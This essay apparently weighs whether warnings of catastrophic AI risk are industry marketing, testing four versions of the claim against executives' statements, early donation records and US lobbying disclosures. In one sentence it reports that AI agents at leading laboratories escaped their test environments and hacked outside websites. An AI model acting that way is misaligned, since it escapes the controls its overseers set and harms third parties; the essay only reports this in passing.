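# Is AI risk talk industry marketing? The claim tested against spending data

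## The claim that AI risk talk is marketing, and what it predicts about money

AI risk talk means public statements that advanced AI could cause catastrophe on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Academics, politicians and campaigners make such statements, as do the heads of several companies that build the technology. Many people find the company heads' statements suspicious and argue that AI risk talk exists, or is as prominent as it is, because it serves the AI industry's commercial interests. This marketing claim has adherents on the left, among critics of corporate power, and on the right, among investors and Republican politicians.

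The claim has at least four versions. The invention version is that AI companies made up the idea of catastrophic AI risk. The sales version is that they talk of danger to make their products look powerful to customers and investors. The capture version is that they talk of danger to obtain rules that burden rivals more than themselves, which is known as regulatory capture. The distraction version is that AI risk talk draws money and attention away from present harms, meaning those that AI already causes or is accused of causing, such as discrimination, labour abuses, surveillance and copyright infringement. Some versions could be true even if others are false. For example, a company could raise its share price by talking of danger without wanting any new law, and a fear that no company invented could still draw money away from work on discrimination.

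The versions also imply different things about money. This helps in testing them, because nobody can inspect an executive's motives but much of the money leaves records. In the US, companies must report what they spend on lobbying Congress, political committees must report what they spend on elections, and charities must report the grants they make.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The best-known piece of AI risk talk is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023 by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Its signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed. They included the chief executives of three leading developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI,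 which makes ChatGPT; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Microsoft's chief technology officer and the heads of the start-ups Inflection AI and Stability AI also signed.

The view that the statement was an advertisement explains Altman's signature more easily than the rest. The first two signatories are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneers who give university affiliations. The list also includes the climate writer Bill McKibben, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe and a sitting member of Congress. Some companies with a great deal of AI to sell were not represented. The organisers noted in *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* that executives from Microsoft and Google had signed but Meta's had not, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, found no signatories from Amazon.

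Critics answered the same day. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, said in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff characterized the executives with a line a man might shout in a bar, "hold me back!" Yet he also wrote in an email to the magazine, "They mean well. Most of them." Other critics make the same concession. A person can believe a warning and also profit from it, so the careful form of the marketing claim is about why executives put their names to these warnings and why the warnings spread so far.

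### The invention version

More people describe the invention version of the claim than defend it. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, comes closest to defending it. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, the heads of several US cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by leaving the evidence of current harm alone and pointing to a far larger harm in the future.

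His evidence is a sequence of events. Official papers on AI from the US government in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 covered proven risks and, by his account, never listed societal collapse. In March 2023 some technology executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them followed it. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of the extinction statement, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

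The idea is older than this chronology, which dates only when officials took it up. In 2024 Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, collected executives' remarks on the subject in The Obsolete Newsletter, and the earliest predate the industry's products. In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk was already giving similar warnings in 2014. It would have taken a good deal of foresight to make these warnings as groundwork for a later sale, though a determined sceptic could read them that way because both men went on to found OpenAI.

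Kayser-Bril partly withdraws the charge. He writes that the executives may have agreed on the strategy at a secret meeting in 2023, but more likely saw that the narrative worked and pushed it. If they pushed an existing story, they did not invent it. The claim of invention can still be tested more narrowly, by checking records for who first paid people to work on catastrophic AI risk and whether those funders had AI to sell.

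### The sales version

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, stated the sales version of the claim in the magazine Undark in 2023: "Doomsaying is great marketing." He reasoned that people who believe AI could end human existence will also believe that it is enormously capable and that those who work on it are important. In his view, businesses and schools that believe this will worry about falling behind if they don't adopt AI. Governments will worry that China will get there first, and will be reluctant to underinvest or regulate heavily.

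In 2026 critics applied the same reasoning to one product, Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic said the model was too dangerous to release to the general public because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that the company instead gave access to a coalition that included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Broadcom, so that its members could find and patch holes in their own systems. Anthropic also supplied $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security.

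*The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026), written for the media-criticism group FAIR, endorsed an explanation by Brian Phillips of The Ringer. Phillips wrote that the industry has run on "wildly overwrought claims" from the beginning and had called a product too dangerous to release before. He noted how strange it would be for Ford's chief executive to launch a pickup truck with speeches about its menace. *Dear AI Companies*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, calls the practice "doom trolling" and also uses Ford as an example. Newport imagined the company publishing a glossy white paper on the chance that its F-150 trucks might burst into flames, and regretting that it could do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers existed.

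The Ford comparison is imperfect because catching fire makes a truck worse, whereas being able to find holes in almost any software makes a model better for a customer who wants holes found. Platformer reported that Mythos owed its dangerous skills to general improvements, not to special training in hacking. An honest warning about such a model could use the same words as an advertisement, so reading Anthropic's announcement more closely will not tell them apart. Looking at costs might, because a company that holds a product back gives up sales, and one that wants only publicity has reason to keep that loss small. The credits are still hard to interpret, since they used up Anthropic's computing capacity but also put the model in front of some of the world's largest buyers of software.

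The other evidence for the sales version is timing. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported that within one fortnight around the start of June 2026, both companies published papers warning that frontier AI was moving faster than regulation could, released their most powerful models so far, and offered developers free tools. In the same fortnight, both filed confidential paperwork for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on the stock market. Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, expected the warnings to get louder as the companies tried to justify their valuations before those sales.

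Companies launch products and raise money all year, so some of their warnings will coincide with these events by chance, and the timing is only suggestive. Proponents of the sales version also have to explain who buys because of fear. The general public seems a poor candidate. In August 2026 Amodei acknowledged that AI is unpopular and called this a serious problem (remarks reproduced in Willison, 2026). He denied that warnings were the main cause, and he rejected the "glitzy marketing campaign" with a positive spin that some people had urged on Anthropic. Those people evidently thought a cheerful message would sell better. Investors, corporate customers and defence ministries are more likely buyers of a frightening product, so a test of the sales version has to look at what companies tell them.

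### The capture version

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay criticizing people who play down what AI may become. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quoted his description of the technology as "a real and mysterious creature". David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

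AI risk talk could benefit large AI companies because frightened legislators are more willing to pass safety laws, which can burden smaller rivals more heavily. These laws bring costs, such as lawyers, audits and reports, that do not shrink with the size of the company. A company with billions in revenue can absorb them, but a start-up may not be able to, so the large company can come out ahead even though the law costs it money. According to Lovely, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who long worked at Meta, has been one of the most vocal promoters of this view. Bode says the companies also want to hurt foreign competitors, and supposes that they hope to write the rules themselves.

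Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei (2025) replied more fully in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts any company with annual revenue below $500 million. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early form of the exemption, and that start-ups were among its most important customers. Proposing such an exemption is hard to reconcile with an aim of crushing start-ups with paperwork.

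404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* observed that many of the industry's critics would nonetheless agree with Sacks that such warnings are self-serving, because they make the companies seem more valuable and powerful. This is the sales version of the claim. Sacks and the industry's left-wing critics are both suspicious of Anthropic, but they disagree about its motives.

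Exempting start-ups does not rule out the capture version either, because start-ups may not be the rivals that matter. Open models, which anyone can download and run, undercut companies that sell access to closed ones. In July 2026 Google and OpenAI joined dozens of other signatories of a letter on open models, and Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described the company as alone in defending a business model on which all three still depend. Amodei responded that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open models and that the less capable ones were "a public good", while pressing for tighter controls, including on advanced chips going to authoritarian governments. Such controls would hamper Chinese developers, who compete with Anthropic, but someone who feared those governments would also want them, so support for the controls does not reveal the motive.

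Sam Altman anticipated the accusation. The day before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said it was a "very difficult needle to thread" to warn that AI would become "really powerful and really scary" without seeming to want regulators to go after start-ups and open-source models, or to favor companies like his own through "regulatory capture" (Mollman, 2023, *What Sam Altman said about AI the day before OpenAI ousted him*).

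### The distraction version

Altman also worried in that conversation that he might appear to be telling policymakers to ignore present harms. Critics had been saying so for months. Baker objected to the extinction statement on the grounds that hypothetical risks distract the public and regulators from "the concrete harms of AI today", in which Baker included exploited labour, stolen data and computing's damage to the climate.

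Calo gives the reasoning in the most detail, and much of it is about budgets. He argued that reducing bias, surveillance or job losses takes staff and money, which displeases shareholders. The market, he noted, had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off members of their privacy, security and ethics teams. Calling attention to a hypothetical threat costs much less. He predicted that action against extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops, and donations to university laboratories willing to use the right language. He agreed that society could in theory attend to both problems, but said that money and attention are finite and that the signers had themselves chosen the word "priority".

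Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, repeated the objection in September 2026 in an Associated Press report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). She said people were again talking about existential risk while giving lower priority to present dangers, and pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. The report listed mass surveillance and the environmental effects of data centres among the topics the companies would rather avoid.

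Unlike the other versions of the claim, the distraction version does not require bad faith. A warning could draw donors away from work on discrimination whether or not it was sincere. The effect depends on whether the supply of money and attention is fixed, as Calo assumes, or whether alarm about AI brings in donors and legislators who would otherwise have ignored the subject. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that it would be reckless to work only on present harms and equally reckless to ignore them, Popular Science reported. A reader replied under Calo's essay that refraining from developing AI would also prevent the harms on his list. Neither response shows that funding did not shift. Grant records can show whether it did, and experiments have tested whether attention shifts.

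Like Shoker, Jensen Huang calls existential fears a "distraction", but the two otherwise have little in common. Huang is chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large AI models. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports his complaint that such fears have no grounding in science.

### Executives who play the danger down

Lovely's main argument in 2024 was that the marketing claim doesn't match how big businesses behave. If fear of extinction helped large technology companies, their chief executives should promote it the most. Nine of the ten most valuable companies in the world were then technology firms, but among the leaders of Big Tech, Lovely found only Musk saying explicitly that AI threatens human existence.

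Most of the other executives played down the risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, quickly or otherwise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google doesn't fit the pattern. He told an interviewer in 2023 that the downside was humanity losing control of the technology, but the broadcaster added a voice-over that turned the exchange into a point about fake images.

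The private conduct that reporters have uncovered supports the same conclusion. Lovely cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg tried to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. He evidently expected AI risk talk to bring regulation that would hurt his company.

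This is good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it is less relevant to the companies critics mostly have in mind. Microsoft and Amazon had profitable businesses that regulators could disrupt. A young laboratory that needs billions of dollars before it has much to sell may instead gain from seeming to hold the most consequential technology in history. A commenter on Lovely's article made a similar point about Altman, saying his conduct fitted someone who hyped extinction risk to win funding and support for OpenAI, then played it down once dropping safety became more profitable. Lovely largely accepted this possibility, though he guessed that Altman had believed what he said in 2015.

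Altman's record up to 2024 does fit. In June 2015 he said AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. By that November he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct and that the best world ever lay ahead. His September 2024 essay, "The Intelligence Age", does not mention extinction. Amodei moved in the same direction, with a long essay in October 2024 on how well things could go. Lovely attributed the change to pressure from investors, from lawyers and, above all, from the prospect of regulation, but acknowledged that the two men might simply have changed their minds.

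### What the same executives say in 2026

The trend has since reversed. In April 2026, after someone firebombed his home, Altman wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported. On 23 September he and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. Altman told diplomats that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be a risk to humanity as a whole, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), another Associated Press story. A few days later, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. If the pause lasted long enough to cost OpenAI money, it is stronger evidence against the marketing claim than a speech is.

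Within two weeks Altman had shifted his emphasis, telling Politico that the world should accept some harm from AI for the sake of its benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, noted that he and Anthropic still differed on regulation. He was referring to misuse, scams and hacks, according to Revell (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks*, so the remark is consistent with what he had said at the UN, though it pushes back against Anthropic's call for slower development. In November he shifted again. Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, reported that he urged more caution in the race to build powerful models and doubted whether Anthropic's approach was safe. Anthropic was preparing its share sale at the time, so doubts about its safety were commercially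 useful to a competitor, whether or not Altman sincerely held them.

Amodei has been more consistent. In January 2026 he published a 38-page essay on the risks of powerful AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026). The essay also criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for its exaggerated language. By June he wanted mandatory third-party testing and wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks, according to Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

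Huang has moved further in the opposite direction and joined the accusers. In September 2026 he said that AI leaders who spread "doomsday narratives" must be doing it for "ulterior reasons", and he put the chance of such a doomsday at zero (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reported that he would rather governments used existing laws than wrote new ones for AI. Lovely's observation therefore still holds for Huang, who has perhaps gained more from the AI boom than any other executive and wants less talk of catastrophe. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warnings because of what Anthropic sells should discount Huang's reassurance for the same reason.

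Altman's public remarks in 2026 fit both the theory that he promotes fear when he needs money and drops it when regulation threatens, and the view that he is sincere. On the first account, fear was useful again because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Asking for new rules also carried little risk, since President Trump had dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" and shown little interest in regulation. On the second account, recent events might have alarmed anyone. The models had become far more capable, and in the preceding months AI agents at leading laboratories had escaped their test environments and hacked into outside websites. Both sides can explain every change in his remarks, but they came up with their explanations afterwards.

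### Fixing the predictions before reading the figures

Spending data also can't support a claim that every possible record would confirm. If a company lobbies for a safety law, a critic can call this regulatory capture. If it lobbies against the law, the critic can call its warnings insincere, and if it doesn't lobby at all, the critic can say it isn't acting on them. The company's defenders can make the same mistake by attributing support for the law to conscience and opposition to a disagreement over drafting.

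In probability theory, a finding multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | true) ÷ P(finding | false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company would support AI regulation if the capture version is true of it, and a 70% chance if its leaders are merely frightened. Learning that it did support regulation multiplies the odds on capture by 80/70, or about 1.14, which takes the reader from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the reader learns instead that the company paid to promote a law whose costs fell mainly on smaller rivals, and gives this a 60% chance under capture and 10% otherwise. The odds rise sixfold, which takes the reader from 50% to 86%. These percentages are only illustrative, but it matters that the reader chooses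 them before seeing the result, because someone who chooses them afterward can get any ratio.

The comparison should also be chosen before looking at the data. A company's safety budget may look huge next to a nonprofit's income and tiny next to the company's own spending on computing, so anyone who picks the comparison afterwards can pick the conclusion. Having hundreds of filings makes this worse, because some figure in them will fit almost any story.

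Calo proposed a mechanism in 2023 and Sacks in October 2025, before the midterm elections of November 2026, so the final spending totals for those elections could not have influenced their reasoning. The predictions in the table follow from this kind of reasoning. Except in the distraction version, each prediction describes, as far as possible, spending that would be surprising if the people giving the warnings simply believed them. The distraction version concerns the effects of the warnings, so it could be true even if everyone is sincere.

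| Version | What it predicts about spending | What would count against it | Which record could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | The first money for work on catastrophic AI risk came from AI companies or from people with a stake in them. | Donors with no AI business paid for the work years before the companies had products to sell. | Grant databases and nonprofit tax filings from before 2022 |
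| Sales | Companies pay to put messages of danger before customers and investors, and spend little on reducing the dangers they name compared with what they spend on products. | Paid advertising leaves danger out, or companies accept large costs because of the risks, such as lost sales or long pauses in training. | Advertising data, company accounts, documents for share sales |
| Capture | The companies that warn most pay lobbyists and back candidates to obtain rules that cost their rivals more than themselves. | They spend to defeat binding rules, or to pass rules that fall mainly on themselves. | Lobbying disclosures, letters on bills, election filings |
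| Distraction | As money for catastrophic risk grows, money for present harms shrinks or stalls, and the same funders move from one to the other. | Both kinds of funding grow, or they come from separate funders who never paid for the other kind. | Grant records and company budgets; for attention, experiments and surveys |

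## Early funding records: who paid for AI risk work before 2022

Dates are enough to test the claim that AI companies made up the idea of catastrophic AI risk. If they did, nobody should have paid for work on it before those companies, or people with money in them, had something to gain. Google and Meta grew out of older internet businesses, but the laboratories whose heads signed the extinction statement are younger. The table lists the main early payments beside those laboratories' founding dates.

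| Year | Money for work on AI risk | AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | The Singularity Institute begins taking tax-deductible gifts | |
| 2006 | Peter Thiel offers the institute $100,000 in matching funds | |
| 2010 | The institute's revenue for the year is $0.9 million | DeepMind begins |
| January 2015 | Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute | |
| Mid-2015 | Open Philanthropy adds $1.2 million | |
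| December 2015 | | OpenAI begins |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy grants $30 million to OpenAI itself | |
| 2021 | The former Singularity Institute's revenue is $25.6 million | Anthropic begins and raises $124 million |

### The Singularity Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research charity in California, dates its founding to 2000 in *Transparency and Financials*. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In April 2001, nine years before DeepMind was founded, the institute's research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky announced in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* that it had become a public charity and could accept tax-deductible donations.

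*Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, a longer notice by Yudkowsky, makes it hard to separate the people who warned about AI from the people who built it. The institute studied "Friendly AI", or how to give a machine benevolent goals, and had begun urging other AI projects to adopt the idea. But its long-term purpose was to build the first AI more capable than humans. A critic could therefore call it an AI developer that raised money by talking up superhuman machines, as OpenAI would do fifteen years later. However, it was a charity with no shareholders and very little money.

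ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a database entry built from tax filings, lists yearly totals from 2010 onward. The institute took in $914,898 in 2010, about 83% from donations and the rest from its programmes. Its revenue from 2010 to 2014, the last full year before OpenAI existed, was roughly $6.3 million.

MIRI's own *Top Contributors* list, last updated in April 2026, names people and organisations that have given at least $5,000 over the charity's whole history. No frontier AI company is on it, including Google and Microsoft, which could have donated in any of those years. The few businesses listed include Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm that gave $132,226, and two start-ups, Quixey and Fathom Computing, which gave $15,000 and $5,500. The list covers only donors who wanted recognition, so it could omit a corporate gift. MIRI says three of its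 largest donors are anonymous investors in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but it dates their gifts to 2017 and later, too late to have funded the earliest work on AI risk.

Peter Thiel, the venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, was the best-known early donor. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* credits Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute (MIRI) from 2004 to 2009, with recruiting him. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a less reliable source than a filing, dates his $100,000 matching offer to February 2006 and says he supplied half of a $400,000 matching fund in May 2007. MIRI puts the Thiel Foundation's total donations at $1,627,000. Thiel had a professional interest in new technology, but he could not have invested in DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic in 2006 because none of them existed yet.

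### The Future of Humanity Institute

In 2005 James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute, a new research group under the philosopher Nick Bostrom (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*). Anders Sandberg, one of the first researchers Bostrom hired, reports in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that 60% of the institute's money up to 2016 came from the Oxford school Martin had endowed, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin and 20% from private donors. The sums he lists add up to a little over £4 million.

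This evidence is weaker than the institute's founding date suggests. The institute's first major project, with European Union money, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and Amlin paid for research into the catastrophe models that insurers share. Bostrom and his colleagues had discussed AI as a threat to humanity for years, but Sandberg writes that it became a major focus only around 2010. The institute held its first AI conference in January 2011, and the speakers included Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind. Oxford's funding for AI risk work therefore began at about the same time as the first modern AI laboratory. The money still came from an endowment and a few private individuals, and Sandberg records no AI company among the institute's main funders.

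The Oxford history also shows that the idea of AI risk travelled from academia to industry. Bostrom had set out to write a book about many existential risks, meaning those that could end humanity or ruin its future. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. Altman, who was then running the start-up investor Y Combinator and would soon help to start an AI company, praised the book as "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, Ough reports.

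### Musk's ten million dollars

The sums grew in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit started the year before, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico that January, and Musk then gave it $10 million. CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Musk advised, dated the gift to 15 January and said most of it would pay for technical research. Musk explained that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered and "I agree with them" (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015). *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) confirmed the sum on the institute's site a week later.

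According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the best account of where the money went, the institute planned to spend $6 million of Musk's gift on a first round of research and received nearly 300 applications. A second funder, Open Philanthropy, thought too many good ones would go unfunded, so it added $1,186,000, about a sixth of the combined total. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had named AI risk a priority in March 2015. The money supported 37 projects. Several were about getting machines to learn what people want, and others covered job losses, autonomous weapons and AI systems that could explain their decisions. Oxford and Cambridge shared a £1 million grant from the programme, according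 to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

In 2015 Open Philanthropy, one of the field's main funders, had reservations about the grant, including that more attention to AI safety might bring "counterproductive regulation". On balance, it expected its grants to make that less likely. Critics who see AI risk talk as a bid for regulation would have to argue that the plan began after 2015.

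Dario Amodei, who is named on the grant page, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and helped review the first round of applications. He later worked at OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic.

### Donors who also paid for AI laboratories

Until 2010, donors gave small sums to charities and universities, and none of the modern AI laboratories existed for them to invest in. After that, some of the same people began funding AI laboratories as well, which gives critics more evidence for their claim. Thiel, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, all invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in January 2014. Musk had already made that investment when he made his gift to the Future of Life Institute.

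OpenAI started as a nonprofit that aimed to develop AI for humanity's benefit (Michigan Public, 2026). In November 2015, a few weeks before the launch, Altman emailed Musk a governance plan, which OpenAI has since published. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity". Because the email was private, it is better evidence of belief than a press release. But Altman wanted money from Musk, who was rich and had been warning about AI in public for more than a year, so the promise would also have made a good pitch.

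Musk also had a competitive reason. Fortune (2023) reported that he has said he wanted a "counterweight to Google", which then had a large lead in AI. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic might well not want one company to control it, but might equally want a laboratory of his own.

The founding donors pledged $1 billion. They included Thiel, Musk, Amazon and the Indian IT company Infosys, according to TechStory. Amazon and Infosys are the first large technology companies to appear as donors in this history, and they pledged their money to an AI laboratory. Much of the $1 billion never arrived. TechStory, drawing on tax filings, put the nonprofit's total donations through 2021 at $133.2 million. Filings show how much a charity received much more reliably than they show who gave it. Musk first said he had given about $100 million and later reduced this to $50 million, while The Tribune's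 *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI* relayed a report that could trace only about $15 million to him.

Tallinn supported both AI risk work and AI companies for the longest time. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* page, which compiles other sources, traces his interest in AI risk to Yudkowsky's influence in 2009, the year before DeepMind began. He then helped to found the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, gave MIRI $1.6 million in his own name, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. If the 2009 date is right, he was concerned about AI risk before he invested in either company. After he invested, nobody can tell from grant records whether that concern or his financial interest motivated him in a given year.

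### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and received a board seat. It hoped to influence OpenAI's governance early on. Other grants to the field were much smaller. That October, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Future of Humanity Institute received £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018.

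Benjamin Hoffman, a former GiveWell analyst, objected at once. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he reasoned that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, the laboratory must have wanted something else. He thought OpenAI gained the endorsement of a respected safety funder, while Open Philanthropy gained an association with an important project.

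Hoffman's premise looks weaker now, because OpenAI probably did need the money. Thirty million dollars is 3% of the $1 billion donors had pledged, but it equals more than a fifth of what OpenAI's nonprofit actually received through 2021. OpenAI's need for money answers only half of his objection, because a laboratory can use the cash and the endorsement at the same time.

The grant is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies invented the danger. A company that had done so would be expected to pay others to spread the story, but here a funder that already believed in the danger paid the company. The grant does show that concern about AI risk could bring a laboratory money years before ChatGPT, and Anthropic's start is stronger evidence of this. Its founders had left OpenAI and presented the new company as a safer developer of the same technology, and the round that Tallinn led raised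 $124 million. MIRI's revenue from 2010 to 2021 totaled about $60 million, more than two-fifths of which arrived in 2021. Anthropic's investors could expect a return and MIRI's donors could not, so the gap doesn't measure how much the fear itself was worth. But a founder who shared the concern, or who could convincingly claim to, could draw on a much larger pool of money than a charity could.

### What the dates settle

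In *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies*, Katja Grace, who has studied AI risk since before most of these companies existed, recalls staying in 2009 with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worried about AI. She counted about twenty of them locally, plus many more who commented on the relevant blogs. In 2016 she led a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent already gave a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace is defending her own field, and a memoir would be thin evidence by itself, but the filings fit her account well. A charity with revenue of $0.9 million is about what one would expect of a movement that small.

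David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that it is "demonstrably false" to call concerns about AI risk a corporate publicity stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said the concerns go back decades, but allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

That concession shows the limit of the argument from dates. One reader of Grace's essay accepted that companies had obviously not invented the idea but could not rule out that they were using it. Another repeated the claim that risk talk is a sales tactic, adding that danger is a convenient subject for a chief executive because it doesn't sound self-serving. This reader also offered an innocent explanation, that people who expect AI to change the world are more likely both to worry about it and to start a company around it. Altman's reading and Amodei's grant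 reviewing fit that explanation, but their early interest doesn't show their motives once they had something to sell.

The records before 2022 are strong evidence against the theory that AI companies invented the idea of AI risk, since donors were paying for work on it years before the first of these laboratories opened. They provide almost no evidence for or against another theory, often confused with the first, that companies later amplified the idea for profit. Kayser-Bril observes that Ursula von der Leyen, seconds after borrowing the language of the extinction statement in 2023, praised the voluntary rules that American AI companies had drawn up for themselves. A company hoping for that result would have found it easier to use an established fear than to create one, so the early donations are about as likely if the companies were cynical as if they were sincere.

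## Lobbying disclosures: how much companies and risk-focused nonprofits spend

A company that wanted to use fear of AI to win favourable rules would eventually have to lobby lawmakers, and its lobbying reports would show how much it spent. Unlike the early donations, these reports cover the years when the companies warning about AI had products to sell. They are good evidence of how much each company spends on influence in Washington, but they give little evidence of what it wants there.

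### What filers must report

The Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbyist as someone who contacts federal officials more than once for a client and spends at least a fifth of their time working for that client on lobbying. It requires an organisation that employs lobbyists to register if it expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, and a lobbying firm to register for each client that pays it more than $3,500.

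Registered organisations file a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter. The report gives the total spent on lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the issues and bills they discussed. The total is a good-faith estimate and includes much more than lobbyists' salaries. If a chief executive flies to Washington to argue for a contract, the company must count the ticket, a share of the executive's pay, and the time a research assistant spent on the talking points.

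The total must also include fees to outside lobbying firms and the part of any trade association dues that pays for lobbying. The outside firms report the same fees as income, so anyone who adds the two sets of public documents together counts those fees twice.

In a typical report, Anthropic disclosed that it spent $1,560,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and that seven of its own employees lobbied the House, the Senate and the White House (Anthropic, 2026).

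### What the reports leave out

Filers do not have to divide the total among issues. Anthropic's subjects that quarter included export controls, military procurement, health care and a children's online safety bill. Its filing would look the same whether it had spent $50,000 or $1 million of the total on any one of them.

Filers also do not have to state which side they took. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists more than a dozen bills and usually describes the company's interest in them as "provisions related to Artificial Intelligence". Under the Clerk's guidance, a filing should have enough detail to inform a member of the public who has no other source, but a reader could not tell from this one whether Anthropic wanted a given bill passed, weakened or defeated. Testing the capture version of the claim therefore requires letters, testimony and public positions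 as well as the filings.

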